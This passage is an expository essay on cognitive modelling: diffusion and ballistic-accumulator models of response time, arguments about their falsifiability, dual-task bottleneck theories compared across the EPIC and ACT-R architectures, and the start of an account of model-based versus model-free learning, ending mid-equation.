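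The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which the evidence pushes the total towards one boundary. The last term is random noise, where *dW* has mean zero and variance *dt*, and *s* sets its size. The person answers when the total reaches a boundary. The response time is the time the total takes to get there plus a non-decision time for seeing the dots and moving the finger.

Psychologists give each parameter a meaning. *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* treats the drift rate as a measure of how easy the task is or how fast the person thinks. The distance between the boundaries measures caution, and a starting point nearer to one boundary represents a bias towards the answer at that boundary.

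The noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong boundary, which is how the model explains errors. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries, the probability of a correct answer, *p*, and the average decision time are

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*va*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a* / 2*v*) × (2*p* − 1)

With *v* = 0.2, *s* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.1, the model predicts that people are right 88 percent of the time and take 190 milliseconds on average to decide. Moving the boundaries apart, to *a* = 0.15, raises the predicted accuracy to 95 percent and the average decision time to 339 milliseconds. The model therefore explains why people who take more care are slower.

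In this simple version, an unbiased person's errors take as long on average as correct answers, but real errors are sometimes faster and sometimes slower. The "full" diffusion model accounts for this by letting some parameters vary between trials. In *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*, the drift rate follows a normal distribution, and the starting point and non-decision time each follow a uniform distribution.

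### A race without noise

Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, proposed the linear ballistic accumulator, or LBA. It has a separate accumulator for each possible answer, and the accumulators race to a shared threshold, *b*. Each one starts with some amount of evidence, *k*, and gains evidence at a steady speed, *d*. After time *t* it holds

*x*(*t*) = *k* + *dt*

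so it reaches the threshold at time (*b* − *k*)/*d*. The first to arrive determines the answer, and the response time is its finishing time plus a non-decision time. The accumulators draw new starting points and speeds on every trial. The starting points are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *A*, and the speeds come from a normal distribution with a higher average for the correct answer.

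An error occurs when chance lets the wrong accumulator reach the threshold first. Suppose that the threshold is 1, the correct accumulator starts at 0 with a speed of 2 units per second, and the wrong one starts at 0.4 with a speed of 1.5. The wrong one reaches the threshold in 400 milliseconds, before the correct one does in 500. If the person is more cautious, raising the threshold to 2, the correct one gets there first, in 1,000 milliseconds compared with 1,067 for the wrong one, because the head start matters less over a longer distance.

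The LBA's parameters have much the same meanings as the diffusion model's. The average speed represents the quality of the evidence, and the threshold represents caution. The interpretations of the other parameters are less settled. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) interprets *A* as sensitivity to prior bias and non-decision time as the time needed to carry out the response. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) also includes the time needed to take in the stimulus in non-decision time.

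The two models have different mechanisms. In the diffusion model, evidence for "left" is also evidence against "right", while in the LBA each accumulator gathers evidence independently of the other. If someone answers the same display in 400 milliseconds on one trial and 700 on another, the difference in the diffusion model comes mainly from chance fluctuations while the person is deciding. In the LBA, the accumulators' starting points and speeds on each trial already fix the response time when accumulation begins.

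Brown and Heathcote showed that the LBA fit data from five published experiments well, usually with one or two fewer parameters than the diffusion model. Earlier noise-free models had failed. In one, the random ray model, a single total moved in a straight line to one of two boundaries, at a speed drawn from a normal distribution. Errors happened when the speed was negative. The model predicted that error times would have their long tail on the fast side, which Brown and Heathcote say never happens in real data.

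The prediction depended on the normal distribution as well as the mechanism, so the behaviour did not necessarily rule out the mechanism. A distribution with a second hump among the negative speeds could have given the errors a realistic spread of times. Brown and Heathcote used a normal distribution in their own model because it was conventional and made the mathematics manageable.

### Fitting any data at all

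In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) dropped such assumptions, letting the speeds follow any distribution, and a different one in each condition. They proved that both kinds of model can then exactly match any pattern of choices and response times.

The proof for the LBA works backwards from the accumulators' finishing times to their speeds. If every accumulator starts at 0 and the threshold is 1, an accumulator that finishes in 200 milliseconds must have a speed of 5 units per second, because speed is distance divided by time.

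Suppose the dots are moving left and, after we subtract the non-decision time, a person's decisions take only four different times:

1. Half of all responses are "left" at 200 milliseconds. The left accumulator must therefore have a speed of 5 on half the trials.
2. Another 10 percent are "right" at 250 milliseconds. The right accumulator can win at that moment only if the left one has not already finished, which is true half the time. It must have a speed of 4 with probability 0.10/0.5 = 0.2.
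3. Another 30 percent are "left" at 400 milliseconds. The right accumulator has not finished by then on 80 percent of trials, so the left one needs a speed of 2.5 with probability 0.30/0.8 = 0.375.
4. The last 10 percent are "right" at 500 milliseconds. The left accumulator is still running with probability 1 − 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125, so the right one needs a speed of 2 with probability 0.10/0.125 = 0.8.

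On the remaining 12.5 percent of trials, the left accumulator can have any speed below 2. The two accumulators now draw their speeds independently, as the LBA requires, and reproduce the data exactly. Real response times take many more values, but the same calculation works with shorter time intervals.

Now suppose that in a second condition the dots are much easier to see, but the person is right only 20 percent of the time. This would be a very strange result, and the model can fit it just as well:

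| Decision | Speed needed | Share of responses, hard dots | Probability of that speed | Share of responses, easy dots | Probability of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, 200 ms | 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Right, 250 ms | 4 | 10% | 0.2 | 30% | 0.333 |
| Left, 400 ms | 2.5 | 30% | 0.375 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Right, 500 ms | 2 | 10% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.667 |

The diffusion model is even easier to fit. If the noise is negligible, the total moves in an almost straight line to one boundary. A modeller can then choose the proportion of upward and downward drift rates to match the choices, and their sizes to match the response times.

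Brown and Heathcote mention in a footnote that Dzhafarov had proved a related theorem in 1993. They thought the theorem offered a way to redescribe data, whereas they were proposing a model that data could refute.

Jones and Dzhafarov also considered assumptions of selective influence. The only one that restricted the models was the assumption that telling people to be fast or accurate does not change the distribution of speeds. Suppose that someone with the first set of speeds in the table becomes more cautious and the threshold rises from 1 to 2. Every accumulator now takes twice as long, but the same one wins on each trial. The model must therefore predict slower responses with no gain in accuracy, which does not match how people behave. It could match their behaviour if the speeds were allowed to change as well. Jones and Dzhafarov considered the assumption theoretically questionable,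 since someone who is trying to be accurate might also take in better evidence.

They also translated the standard models, with all their usual assumptions, into a scheme named after the psychologist Robert Grice, in which the threshold varies between trials instead of the speed. A decision takes 200 milliseconds if the speed is 5 and the threshold is 1, but also if the speed is 1 and the threshold is 0.2. In the first case the person had unusually good evidence, and in the second they were unusually incautious. As with Anderson's pictures and propositions, translating between the two accounts does not change the predicted behaviour, but a psychologist would draw different conclusions from their parameters about what happened on that trial.

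### Which assumptions do the work?

Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown replied in *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014). They agreed that some assumptions needed more scrutiny, but did not find the theorem surprising. A model with infinitely flexible distributions can fit anything, which they said was why nobody had proposed one in over fifty years of research. They also rejected the conclusion that existing models owe their success to assumptions about distributions.

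Philip Smith, Ratcliff and Gail McKoon objected that the theorem did not really concern the diffusion model. In the standard version, most of the variation in response times comes from noise during the decision. The versions that can fit anything have almost no such noise, so the three did not consider them diffusion models in any useful sense.

In their rejoinder to both replies, Jones and Dzhafarov maintained that the models' predictions come from auxiliary assumptions. Modellers had never presented the normal distribution as part of their theory of how people decide, yet without it and the assumption about instructions, the theory ruled out no possible result.

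Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon have a good point, because a model with substantial noise cannot fit everything. For example, it could not produce decisions that all take exactly 400 milliseconds. But the usual practice of fixing *s* at 0.1 only sets the units and does not guarantee substantial noise, since large enough values of *v* and *a* would make the noise negligible. To exclude the unfalsifiable versions, a theorist has to say how large the noise is relative to the other parameters, and preferably why.

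It also seems too strong to attribute a good fit entirely to the distributions. A normal distribution of speeds predicts no response times until a model specifies how the speeds produce responses, so a good fit supports the combination, as with Anderson's representations and processes. But Brown and Heathcote mention that the LBA could use a lognormal distribution, which has no negative speeds. If the normal version had fitted badly, they could have changed the distribution and kept the race. Since a bad fit would not have counted heavily against the race, a good fit is not strong evidence for it.

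### When a good fit is persuasive

Roberts and Pashler made a more general version of this argument fourteen years before the theorem. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), they argued that psychologists were wrong to trust a theory just because it closely fitted their data. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, whether the data were precise enough to rule those results out, and whether any of them had been likely beforehand.

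The unrestricted LBA fails on the first question because it could have fitted any results. For a restricted model, all three questions matter. Suppose a model predicts that errors will be 20 to 60 milliseconds slower than correct answers, and the observed difference is 40. If the margin of error is 100 milliseconds either way, errors might be faster than correct answers, so the agreement is little evidence for the model. If the margin is 10 milliseconds, the data exclude the results the model rules out. Even then, the agreement would be unimpressive if nobody had reason to expect errors to be faster.

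Ratcliff took up this challenge for the diffusion model in 2002, showing that it could fit real data from a brightness task but not fake data that looked plausible. The standard model therefore does rule out some believable results. Given the theorem, though, such a failure may come from the model's auxiliary assumptions and not from the idea of accumulating evidence.

Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, developed Roberts and Pashler's idea by comparing the results a theory predicts in advance with those that seemed plausible in advance. A theory gains strong support only if it passes a test it might plausibly have failed.

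The same problem affects arguments about which organisms have minds. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argued in 2018 that mathematical models can correct our prejudice in favour of human-like creatures. Researchers had fitted the diffusion model to the behaviour of fruit flies, and Figdor called the fit excellent evidence, though not proof, that the flies make decisions by accumulating evidence, as people are thought to.

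Gamboa (2024) disagrees in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*. Some equations only predict behaviour, as Snell's law predicts how far light will bend without explaining why. *Mimosa* plants fold their leaves when disturbed, but gradually stop responding to harmless drops of water. An equation for animal learning might fit this decline closely without showing that the plant learns as animals do. Gamboa argues that even a process model that fits the behaviour of plants, bacteria or flies is not, by itself, strong evidence that they have any cognitive process, and is even weaker evidence that they share one with humans.

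Gamboa leaves open whether flies can decide and whether models can help us find out. The argument also applies to human data, but we have other reasons to believe that people make decisions, whereas for a bacterium, a model's fit to its behaviour may be most of the evidence.

### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

Even if a good fit is weak evidence about the mechanism, the parameters might still be useful measures of how easy a decision was or how cautiously it was made. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) tested this by asking experts to work out how experimental conditions differed without telling them what the experimenters had changed.

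Twenty psychology students judged the direction of moving dots over 18 blocks of 156 trials. The researchers made three kinds of change:

- **Ease:** either 10 or 20 percent of the dots moved in the same direction.
- **Caution:** in some blocks people were told to be fast and saw a warning if they took longer than 0.8 seconds. In others they were told to be accurate and saw a message after each error.
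- **Bias:** in some blocks one direction was twice as common as the other, and people knew which.

The researchers used these trials to assemble 14 data sets, each with two conditions. For example, one set compared hard dots under speed instructions with easy dots under accuracy instructions, and another had no difference between its conditions. Seventeen teams analysed every set and judged whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time were each higher in one condition, higher in the other or the same in both, which made 56 judgements per team. The researchers had not tried to change non-decision time, so they counted only "the same" as correct for that parameter.

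No two teams used the same procedure. On average they were right 71 percent of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33 percent, but always answering "the same" would have scored 52 percent, because that was correct for 29 of the 56 judgements. The best team, which used a quick method of estimating the simple diffusion model, scored 84 percent. The two teams that used summary statistics and rules of thumb instead of fitting a model did about as well as those using diffusion models. Dutilh and colleagues point out that these rules came from long experience with the models.

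The choice of model mattered most when the instructions changed. For easy dots, people were right 85 percent of the time and took 490 milliseconds under speed instructions, compared with 95 percent and 630 milliseconds under accuracy instructions. If we add 300 milliseconds of non-decision time to the earlier diffusion example, moving the boundaries alone produces almost the same change. But based on the full spread of response times, most teams using diffusion models concluded that non-decision time was also longer under accuracy instructions. Teams using the LBA tended to conclude instead that the task had become easier.

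By the original scoring, both conclusions were mistakes, because the instructions should have affected only caution. But this is a selective influence assumption, and it may be false. Earlier research suggested that people who are told to be accurate may also try harder, which would improve their evidence, or may take longer to make the movement. Dutilh and colleagues therefore scored the answers again under each of these assumptions. (The "caution and ease" column leaves out three data sets where the two effects would have pulled in opposite directions.)

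| Teams' method | Correct if instructions change caution only | Correct if they change caution and ease | Correct if they change caution and non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple diffusion model | 74% | 78% | 83% |
| Full diffusion model | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| LBA | 66% | 76% | 56% |
| No fitted model | 74% | 84% | 66% |

The LBA is almost as accurate as the diffusion models if accuracy instructions make people process the dots better, but much less accurate if the instructions make people respond more slowly after deciding. We cannot determine from the experiment which is true, because nobody measured effort or movement time separately. The assumption in doubt, that instructions do not change the speed of accumulation, is the one that Jones and Dzhafarov found to restrict the models. If it is false, modellers lose a constraint that helped make their theories testable.

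Most teams failed to detect bias in three data sets where it should have been present, but the bias was probably absent, so these misses don't show a flaw in the models. In those data sets, the biased condition also had accuracy instructions, and people's responses under those instructions showed no clear sign of bias.

The study gives psychologists some reason to use the parameters as measures. Teams with different models often reached the same conclusion, and even the model classes that differed most agreed on 62 percent of judgements. But this agreement is not evidence for either mechanism. One model relies on noise during the decision and the other has none, so if both can measure ease about equally well, we cannot infer from their success whether the noise exists.

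The parameters are also less trustworthy when the models divide an effect among them differently. An earlier study found that practice reduces both the distance between the boundaries and non-decision time. Dutilh and colleagues now suggest that perhaps people only became less cautious, and the diffusion model spread that effect over two parameters. If so, the shorter non-decision time is not evidence that people also got faster at seeing or moving.

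Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, looked for a further constraint in the display. The dots that moved together shifted by one pixel every six frames, or once every tenth of a second, so people could not have seen any consistent motion at the very beginning of a trial. Most models, however, assume that evidence arrives at full strength as soon as the decision process starts. When Smith and Lilburn reanalysed the data with a diffusion model in which the evidence builds up gradually, the model fitted better overall and its parameter values made more sense given what is known about how people see such displays. They argue that more blinded studies will achieve little unless researchers take account of how people see the stimulus. The choices and response times alone could not have supplied this evidence from vision research.

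## Is there a bottleneck in doing two tasks at once?

The diffusion model and the LBA describe a person making one quick decision. When people have to make two at almost the same time, the second is usually late. Suppose someone hears a tone and says whether it was high or low, and also sees a letter and presses a key to identify it. If the letter appears a second after the tone, they press the key about as fast as they would with no other task. If the letter appears within a tenth of a second of the tone, the first task can delay the second by several hundred milliseconds, according to *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*. The answer to the tone is often no slower than usual.

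This delay is called the psychological refractory period, by analogy with the short time after a nerve cell fires when it will not normally fire again. It occurs even when one signal is a sound and the other a picture, and when one response uses the voice and the other a foot, so competition for the same sense organ or muscles cannot fully explain it.

### One teller, two customers

Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, attributes the delay to a bottleneck in choosing responses. People can see the letter while still dealing with the tone, but they cannot choose a key until they have chosen a word.

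Suppose the tone task takes 500 milliseconds, with 150 for hearing, 200 for choosing and 150 for speaking. The letter task takes 400, with 150 for seeing, 150 for choosing and 100 for pressing. If the letter appears 1,000 milliseconds after the tone, the tone task is already over, so the person presses the key 400 milliseconds after the letter appears.

If the letter appears only 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has seen it by 200 milliseconds after the tone, but is busy choosing the word until 350. They choose the key between 350 and 500, and press it at 600. Measured from the letter's appearance, the response takes 550 milliseconds, which is 150 longer than before. With a gap of 100 milliseconds, they still press the key at 600, so the response takes 500. Each extra millisecond of gap shortens the response time by a millisecond, until the gap reaches 200 and choosing the key no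 longer has to wait. A graph of response time against gap therefore has a slope of −1 up to that point, and real experiments often come close to this slope at short gaps.

Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. If the first customer takes longer at the window, both customers are delayed, but taking longer to count the money afterwards doesn't delay the second. The second customer can fill in a form slowly while waiting without losing any time, but any extra time with the teller lengthens that customer's visit.

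Experiments have supported these predictions. In one, people pressed either one key or three in the first task, depending on which signal appeared. Three presses took 489 milliseconds longer to complete than one, but delayed the second response by only 64 milliseconds. Making the second signal fainter, which slows perception, delays the second response less at short gaps, because people can use the waiting time to see the signal. In another experiment, people pressed a key in the second task according to the size of a shape. Mixing up which key went with which size added about 60 milliseconds to the second response at every gap, as extra time with the teller should.

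### Three other ways to produce the delay

David Meyer and David Kieras argued that no such limit is necessary. *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) introduced EPIC, their cognitive architecture, which is a general framework for building models of many tasks. A model in EPIC consists of if-then rules, such as "if the tone is high, say 'high'". In EPIC, any number of rules can apply at once, so people can choose both responses together, and the limits are in the eyes, hands and voice.

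In EPIC, the delay is a strategy. Experimenters usually tell people to respond to the first signal first, so people hold back the second response to be sure of the order. In the example with a 50-millisecond gap, they have chosen the key by 350 milliseconds but don't start pressing it until they have spoken, at 500. They press it at 600, the same time the bottleneck model predicts.

In 2003, Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicoeur proposed that people make both choices at once but divide a limited capacity between them, much as in the parallel memory search that mimics Sternberg's serial one. Suppose the tone gets three-quarters of the capacity while both choices are under way. When the choices start to overlap at 200 milliseconds, the word still needs 150 milliseconds' worth of work, which takes 200 at the reduced capacity. In that time, the person also does 50 milliseconds' worth of work on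 the key. The remaining 100 get the full capacity, so the person finishes choosing the key at 500 milliseconds and presses it at 600, as in the bottleneck model. The only difference is that they say the word 50 milliseconds later. If the tone gets all the capacity, this difference disappears and the model becomes the bottleneck model.

The fourth account comes from John Anderson, who in 1978 offered a proof that behaviour could not settle the form of mental images. In *Serial Modules in Parallel*, Byrne and Anderson (2001) combined ACT-R, an architecture Anderson had since developed, with senses and movements modelled on EPIC's. ACT-R also uses if-then rules, but it applies only one at a time, and each takes at least 50 milliseconds. Central processing is therefore serial, but a simple choice may occupy it only briefly.

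To compare ACT-R with the others, suppose choosing the word takes one 50-millisecond rule, and preparing and saying it takes 300 milliseconds. The first task still takes 500 milliseconds in total. The person can choose the key while preparing to speak, and then holds back the key press, as in EPIC. All four models now predict the same response times for the second task, both at the two gaps in the table and at others.

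| Model | First response, 50 ms gap | Second response, 50 ms gap | Second response, 1,000 ms gap | Harder second choice, 50 ms gap | Harder second choice, 1,000 ms gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 500 | 550 | 400 | 650 | 500 |
| Shared capacity | 550 | 550 | 400 | 650 | 500 |
| EPIC, second response held back | 500 | 550 | 400 | 550 | 500 |
| ACT-R, second response held back | 500 | 550 | 400 | 550 | 500 |

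### A harder second choice

The last two columns show what happens if choosing the key takes 100 milliseconds longer. In the bottleneck and shared-capacity models, the extra time always delays the response. In EPIC, it has no effect at the short gap, because the person would have been waiting anyway.

Meyer, Kieras and colleagues tested this in 1999. In one experiment, people judged a tone and then pressed a key to show where a letter O had appeared. The keys were in the same order as the positions in the easy version and in a scrambled order in the hard one. Scrambling slowed the second response by about 150 milliseconds when the gap between the tone and the letter was longest, but by only 100 when it was shortest. This might have been because both responses used the hands, which could create a second bottleneck in movement. But when people answered the tone aloud, the slowdown still shrank,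 from about 90 milliseconds at the longest gap to 40 at the shortest. The researchers took this as evidence that people choose both responses at once.

Byrne and Anderson showed that ACT-R could explain the results without assuming that people choose both responses at once. In their model, a person recalls which finger goes with each position, and recall takes *e*^(−*A*) seconds, where *A* is the memory's activation (how readily it comes to mind). They set *A* at 3.8 for the easy version and 2.3 for the hard one, so recall takes about 22 and 100 milliseconds, respectively, before the model adds random variation. At short gaps, some of this recall happens while the hand or voice is preparing the first response.

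They chose these values to fit response times at the longest gap only. The model then accurately predicted how much the slowdown would shrink at shorter gaps. The experiments are therefore evidence against a bottleneck that stays busy until the first response is nearly ready, but not against a serial stage that finishes quickly.

### What practice can remove

If people delay the second response by choice, they should be able to stop. Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, gave students a tone task and a position task with the signals at the same moment. Both tasks had equal priority, the students could respond in either order, and they earned money for speed. After five sessions and about 2,000 trials of each task, they were almost as fast at both tasks together as at either alone:

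| Task | Alone, fifth session (ms) | Together, fifth session (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Say a number for the tone | 445 | 456 |
| Press a key for the position | 279 | 283 |

The same people then did the tasks under the usual refractory-period instructions, with the tone first and the position second, and the delay came back. A fixed bottleneck should not disappear and reappear with the instructions, so Schumacher and colleagues concluded that people had been postponing the second response deliberately.

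A defender of the bottleneck can reply that the two choices never overlapped. People pressed the key in less than 300 milliseconds, so they may have chosen it before they finished identifying the tone. Byrne and Anderson built an ACT-R model that worked this way, and it showed almost no interference. When the tone must come first, this schedule is impossible, so the return of the delay does not prove that the delay was optional either.

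Schumacher and colleagues anticipated this objection and made the position task harder by scrambling the keys, so that the two tasks took about equally long. After six sessions, some of the 11 new participants could do both almost without interference, but others could not. On average, people were still 96 milliseconds slower on the tone task and 56 milliseconds slower on the position task when they did both. EPIC's supporters attribute this to how cautious each person preferred to be. They may be right, but the mean times alone are about as consistent with a bottleneck.

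Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues also delayed the visual signal and still found almost perfect time-sharing. *Learning to achieve perfect timesharing*, by Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne, nevertheless reproduced their results in ACT-R, including detailed distributions of response times. In the model, practice reduces the central work on each task to a single rule that takes 50 milliseconds. The two tasks often need their rules at different times. When they need them at the same time, one task waits no more than 50 milliseconds, so practice makes the serial and parallel models harder to tell apart.

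Byrne and Anderson therefore used tasks that require more thought. In one experiment, people multiplied two spoken digits and said the answer, while also checking a sum on a screen and pressing a key. They could respond in either order, but the refractory delay was about as large as in an earlier version with a fixed order. In another experiment, people saw three digits, such as 3 4 7. They checked whether the first two added up to the third, and also said the sum or product of the first and last. The second response came on average 57 milliseconds later than if they had done the tasks one after the other.

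These results fit ACT-R better than EPIC, because people who could do both sums at once had good reason to, since they would finish earlier. But Byrne and Anderson do not claim to have refuted EPIC, in which working in parallel is always optional. They also accept that a limited capacity shared between the tasks could produce the same slowing. Their participants had far less practice than Schumacher's, and EPIC's supporters expect interference until people have turned a task's instructions into fluent rules. A fairer test would train people on the arithmetic for several thousand trials.

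People's apparent preference for serial processing is also ambiguous. In the shared-capacity example, dividing capacity delays the first response by 50 milliseconds without making the second any earlier, so even someone who could work on both tasks at once would do better to finish one first. *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing* reports that people seem to shift towards parallel processing when short gaps become more likely. If so, at least part of the usual delay reflects how people adapt to the experiment.

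### Newell's case for breadth

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought psychologists made their task harder by building a separate model for every experiment. He proposed that a single architecture with fixed parts should account for many tasks. A modeller who can choose how long each processing step takes in each experiment can imitate almost any behaviour. If the same times have to work in every experiment, a change that improves one model's fit may worsen the fit of several others.

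For example, in Byrne and Anderson's model of one tone task, two rules take 50 milliseconds each, identifying the tone takes 95, preparing a finger movement takes 150, starting it takes 50 and closing the key takes 10, for a total of 405 milliseconds. Doubling the time per rule to improve the fit of some other model would raise the total to 505, which would no longer match the data.

Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, explains why comparing architectures is still difficult. Most are Turing-equivalent, meaning that each can compute whatever the others can, given enough time and memory. Varma points out that mimicry theorems, including Anderson's 1978 proof, also seem to undercut the hope of using response times and errors to tell them apart.

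Newell's argument partly answers the theorems. Anderson's proof lets a rival model run its extra translation steps as fast as necessary, which an architecture with fixed step times rules out. Turing-equivalent systems can also differ in speed. ACT-R could imitate two EPIC rules firing together, but only by firing them one after the other, which would take at least 100 milliseconds instead of 50. But other parts of a model can hide the extra 50 milliseconds, as the time spent preparing a movement does in the refractory-period experiments.

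In practice, some of the fixed parts vary between models. Byrne and Anderson kept the time per rule at 50 milliseconds throughout, but the number that converts activation into recall time was 1.0 in their models of simple tasks and 0.65, 0.55 and 0.65 in their three new experiments. They justified the lower values partly by noting that some groups of participants were faster. More impressively, they set most of these numbers using people's performance on each task alone, and the models then predicted performance on both tasks together quite well.

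Newell also did not think researchers should abandon an architecture over one failed prediction. According to Varma, Newell favoured treating architectures as research programmes, an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Researchers keep a programme's central claims and revise the assumptions around them for as long as this leads to new discoveries. This is sensible advice for people developing an architecture, but it gives supporters of both EPIC and ACT-R a reason to carry on.

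Varma suggests that many comparisons fail because researchers compare architectures at the wrong level. Asking whether if-then rules or the links of a neural network are better for understanding sentences favours the rules, because a network needs whole patterns of links to represent a sentence's structure. Comparing at the right level would be fairer, but two architectures could still do equally well.

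Predicting behaviour across many tasks is not enough by itself either, since Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices, also does this. Newell's argument has force because it requires a model to use the same parts for each task. EPIC has met this requirement to some extent, with models of aircraft cockpit operation, computer use and the refractory period. But the modeller also has to write a new strategy for each task.

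### Visual search without hidden shifts of attention

An EPIC model shows how much depends on the strategy. Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, modelled three visual-search tasks in which people reported whether a target was present among 3 to 18 objects. The target was a 2 among 5s, a red bar among green ones, or a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones. The data came from a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, with nine or ten people in each task and 4,000 trials per person.

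When the target was present, each extra object added about 43 milliseconds to the search for a 2, about 9 milliseconds to the search for a red vertical bar and almost nothing to the search for a red bar. Moving the eyes to each object would take far longer, because they usually rest in one place for about 250 milliseconds. Following a theory that Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade published in 1980, many psychologists inferred that people move their attention from object to object without moving their eyes, which is called covert attention.

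Kieras and Meyer replace these hidden shifts with eye movements that take in several objects at a time. In their model, the chance of seeing a feature falls with its distance from the centre of gaze, measured in degrees (a thumb at arm's length covers about two). The chance of recognising a digit's shape is 99 percent at two degrees, 48 percent at five and less than 1 percent at eight. The chance of detecting a bar's colour is still about 88 percent at 15 degrees. Finding the digit 2 therefore takes several eye movements, but far fewer than one per object, and finding a red bar may take none.

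The model also includes crowding, in which the features of neighbouring objects get mixed up. A red horizontal bar beside a green vertical one may look red and vertical. The basic strategy was to respond "present" as soon as anything looked like the target, and it produced far too many false alarms in this task. Kieras and Meyer had the model look again at an apparent target before responding, but it then searched too long when there was no target. They limited it to three eye movements, and finally added a quick check before some "absent" responses. In the search for the red bar among green ones, the best strategy was to keep the eyes still.

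The final models closely matched all 48 averages, half of them response times and half error rates. Predicted times were off by 44 milliseconds on average, or about 5 percent, and error rates by 0.3 percentage points. Kieras and Meyer adjusted at least eight numbers: two each for shape, colour and orientation, plus the rate of accidental key presses and the limit on eye movements. They also used three strategies. Eight numbers for 48 averages is not excessive, but there is no obvious way to decide how many adjusted numbers the strategies should count as. Kieras and Meyer say choosing a strategy is similar to setting a parameter.

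They try to limit this freedom by changing their models in a fixed order. They adjust vision and movement first, change the strategy only if that fails, and add a new mental mechanism only as a last resort. They also report the models that failed, so readers can see what each addition contributed. But this order makes it unlikely that they will ever add covert attention to a model, because they always try to repair the model with a new strategy first.

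The good fit shows that covert attention is not necessary to explain these averages. Kieras and Meyer call it "likely irrelevant", but that does not follow, because they did not compare their model with a covert-attention model given the same freedom. Their model also predicts that similarity among the other objects makes no difference, although earlier experiments found that searching is harder when those objects differ from one another. They suggest that crowding might explain this, or that the model may need another strategy.

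Eye tracking would test the model better than another set of response times. Wolfe and colleagues told people to keep looking at the centre but did not record their eyes. With settings close to the final ones, the model makes about nine eye movements before deciding that there is no 2 among 18 objects. If people made only one or two and took just as long, the model would be wrong, however well it fit the response times.

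### Anderson looks beyond response times

Anderson never found a way around his own proof using behavioural evidence alone. In 1990 he proposed rational analysis, which starts with the problem a person faces and works out what behaviour would solve it best. In the case of memory, people have stored far more than they can search each time they need a fact. The best policy is to make the memories they are most likely to need the easiest to recall. People tend to need again what they have used recently and often, so memory should favour those things, however the brain stores them.

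This appealed to Anderson because the prediction depends on facts about the environment that researchers can check, such as how often a word that appeared yesterday appears again today. Researchers do not have to choose between representations that behaviour cannot distinguish. Anderson then built the result into ACT-R, where a memory's activation, *A*, reflects the odds that a person will need it. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to *A*, which halves recall time because recall time is proportional to *e*^(−*A*).

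Rational analysis explains why memory works as it does but leaves the mechanism open. Varma notes that ACT-R and Newell's architecture, Soar, both treat thinking as rational but choose actions differently. ACT-R estimates probabilities and expected benefits, while Soar ranks the options by preference. A modeller also has to decide what people are trying to achieve and how strongly effort deters them, so a poor fit may mean only that these assumptions were wrong.

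Anderson thought in 1978 that physiological evidence might help identify the mechanism, and he later turned to it. He linked each part of ACT-R, such as recall or vision, to a region of the brain and used the model to predict how active that region would be. Suppose one model of a task spends 300 milliseconds on recall and 200 on vision, and another spends 200 on recall and 300 on vision. Both predict a response after 500 milliseconds, but the first predicts 50 percent more activity in the recall region. Researchers can therefore use brain imaging to reject a model that predicts the right total time but divides it wrongly between the parts.

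This test works only if each region does the job that ACT-R gives it and becomes more active the longer it does that job. It is also poorly suited to showing whether two rules can fire together, because a rule takes 50 milliseconds and the blood-flow signal that scanners measure unfolds over seconds. The location of the activity may not help much either, because *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks* found that the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobes, is active both when people are delayed in choosing a response and when the delay is at another stage.

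## Does a choice come from planning or from habit?

Someone who returns to the café where they had a good lunch last week may have compared it with the alternatives, or may just be repeating a choice that turned out well. Psychologists often describe these as two ways of learning from reward. A model-based learner plans using an internal map, or model, of what leads to what. A model-free learner has no such map and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. Many researchers treat model-free learning as the mechanism of habit, though others dispute this.

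The traditional way to tell planning from habit is to make one of the rewards unappealing. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for another. Experimenters then make it ill after it eats one of the flavours away from the levers, and return it to the levers, which no longer deliver pellets. A rat that plans using its knowledge of which lever delivers which flavour should avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness, while a rat acting from habit, called model-free, should press both as before because both delivered pellets in the past.

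### A reward in an unexpected place

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task that separates the two kinds of learning over hundreds of choices, without spoiling a reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes this "two-step task". On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to one screen, say a blue one, 70 percent of the time and to a pink one 30 percent of the time. For B, the percentages are reversed. The person then chooses between two more symbols on that screen and either wins some money or doesn't. The chance of winning is different for each of the four second-step symbols and drifts slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so people have to keep learning.

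Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the pink screen, which rarely follows A, and wins. A model-free learner will be more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner will be more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to the pink screen, where the reward was.

We can put numbers on this if we pretend that each screen has only one symbol. The model-free learner adjusts its value for the symbol it chose by a fraction of the surprise:

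new value of A = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

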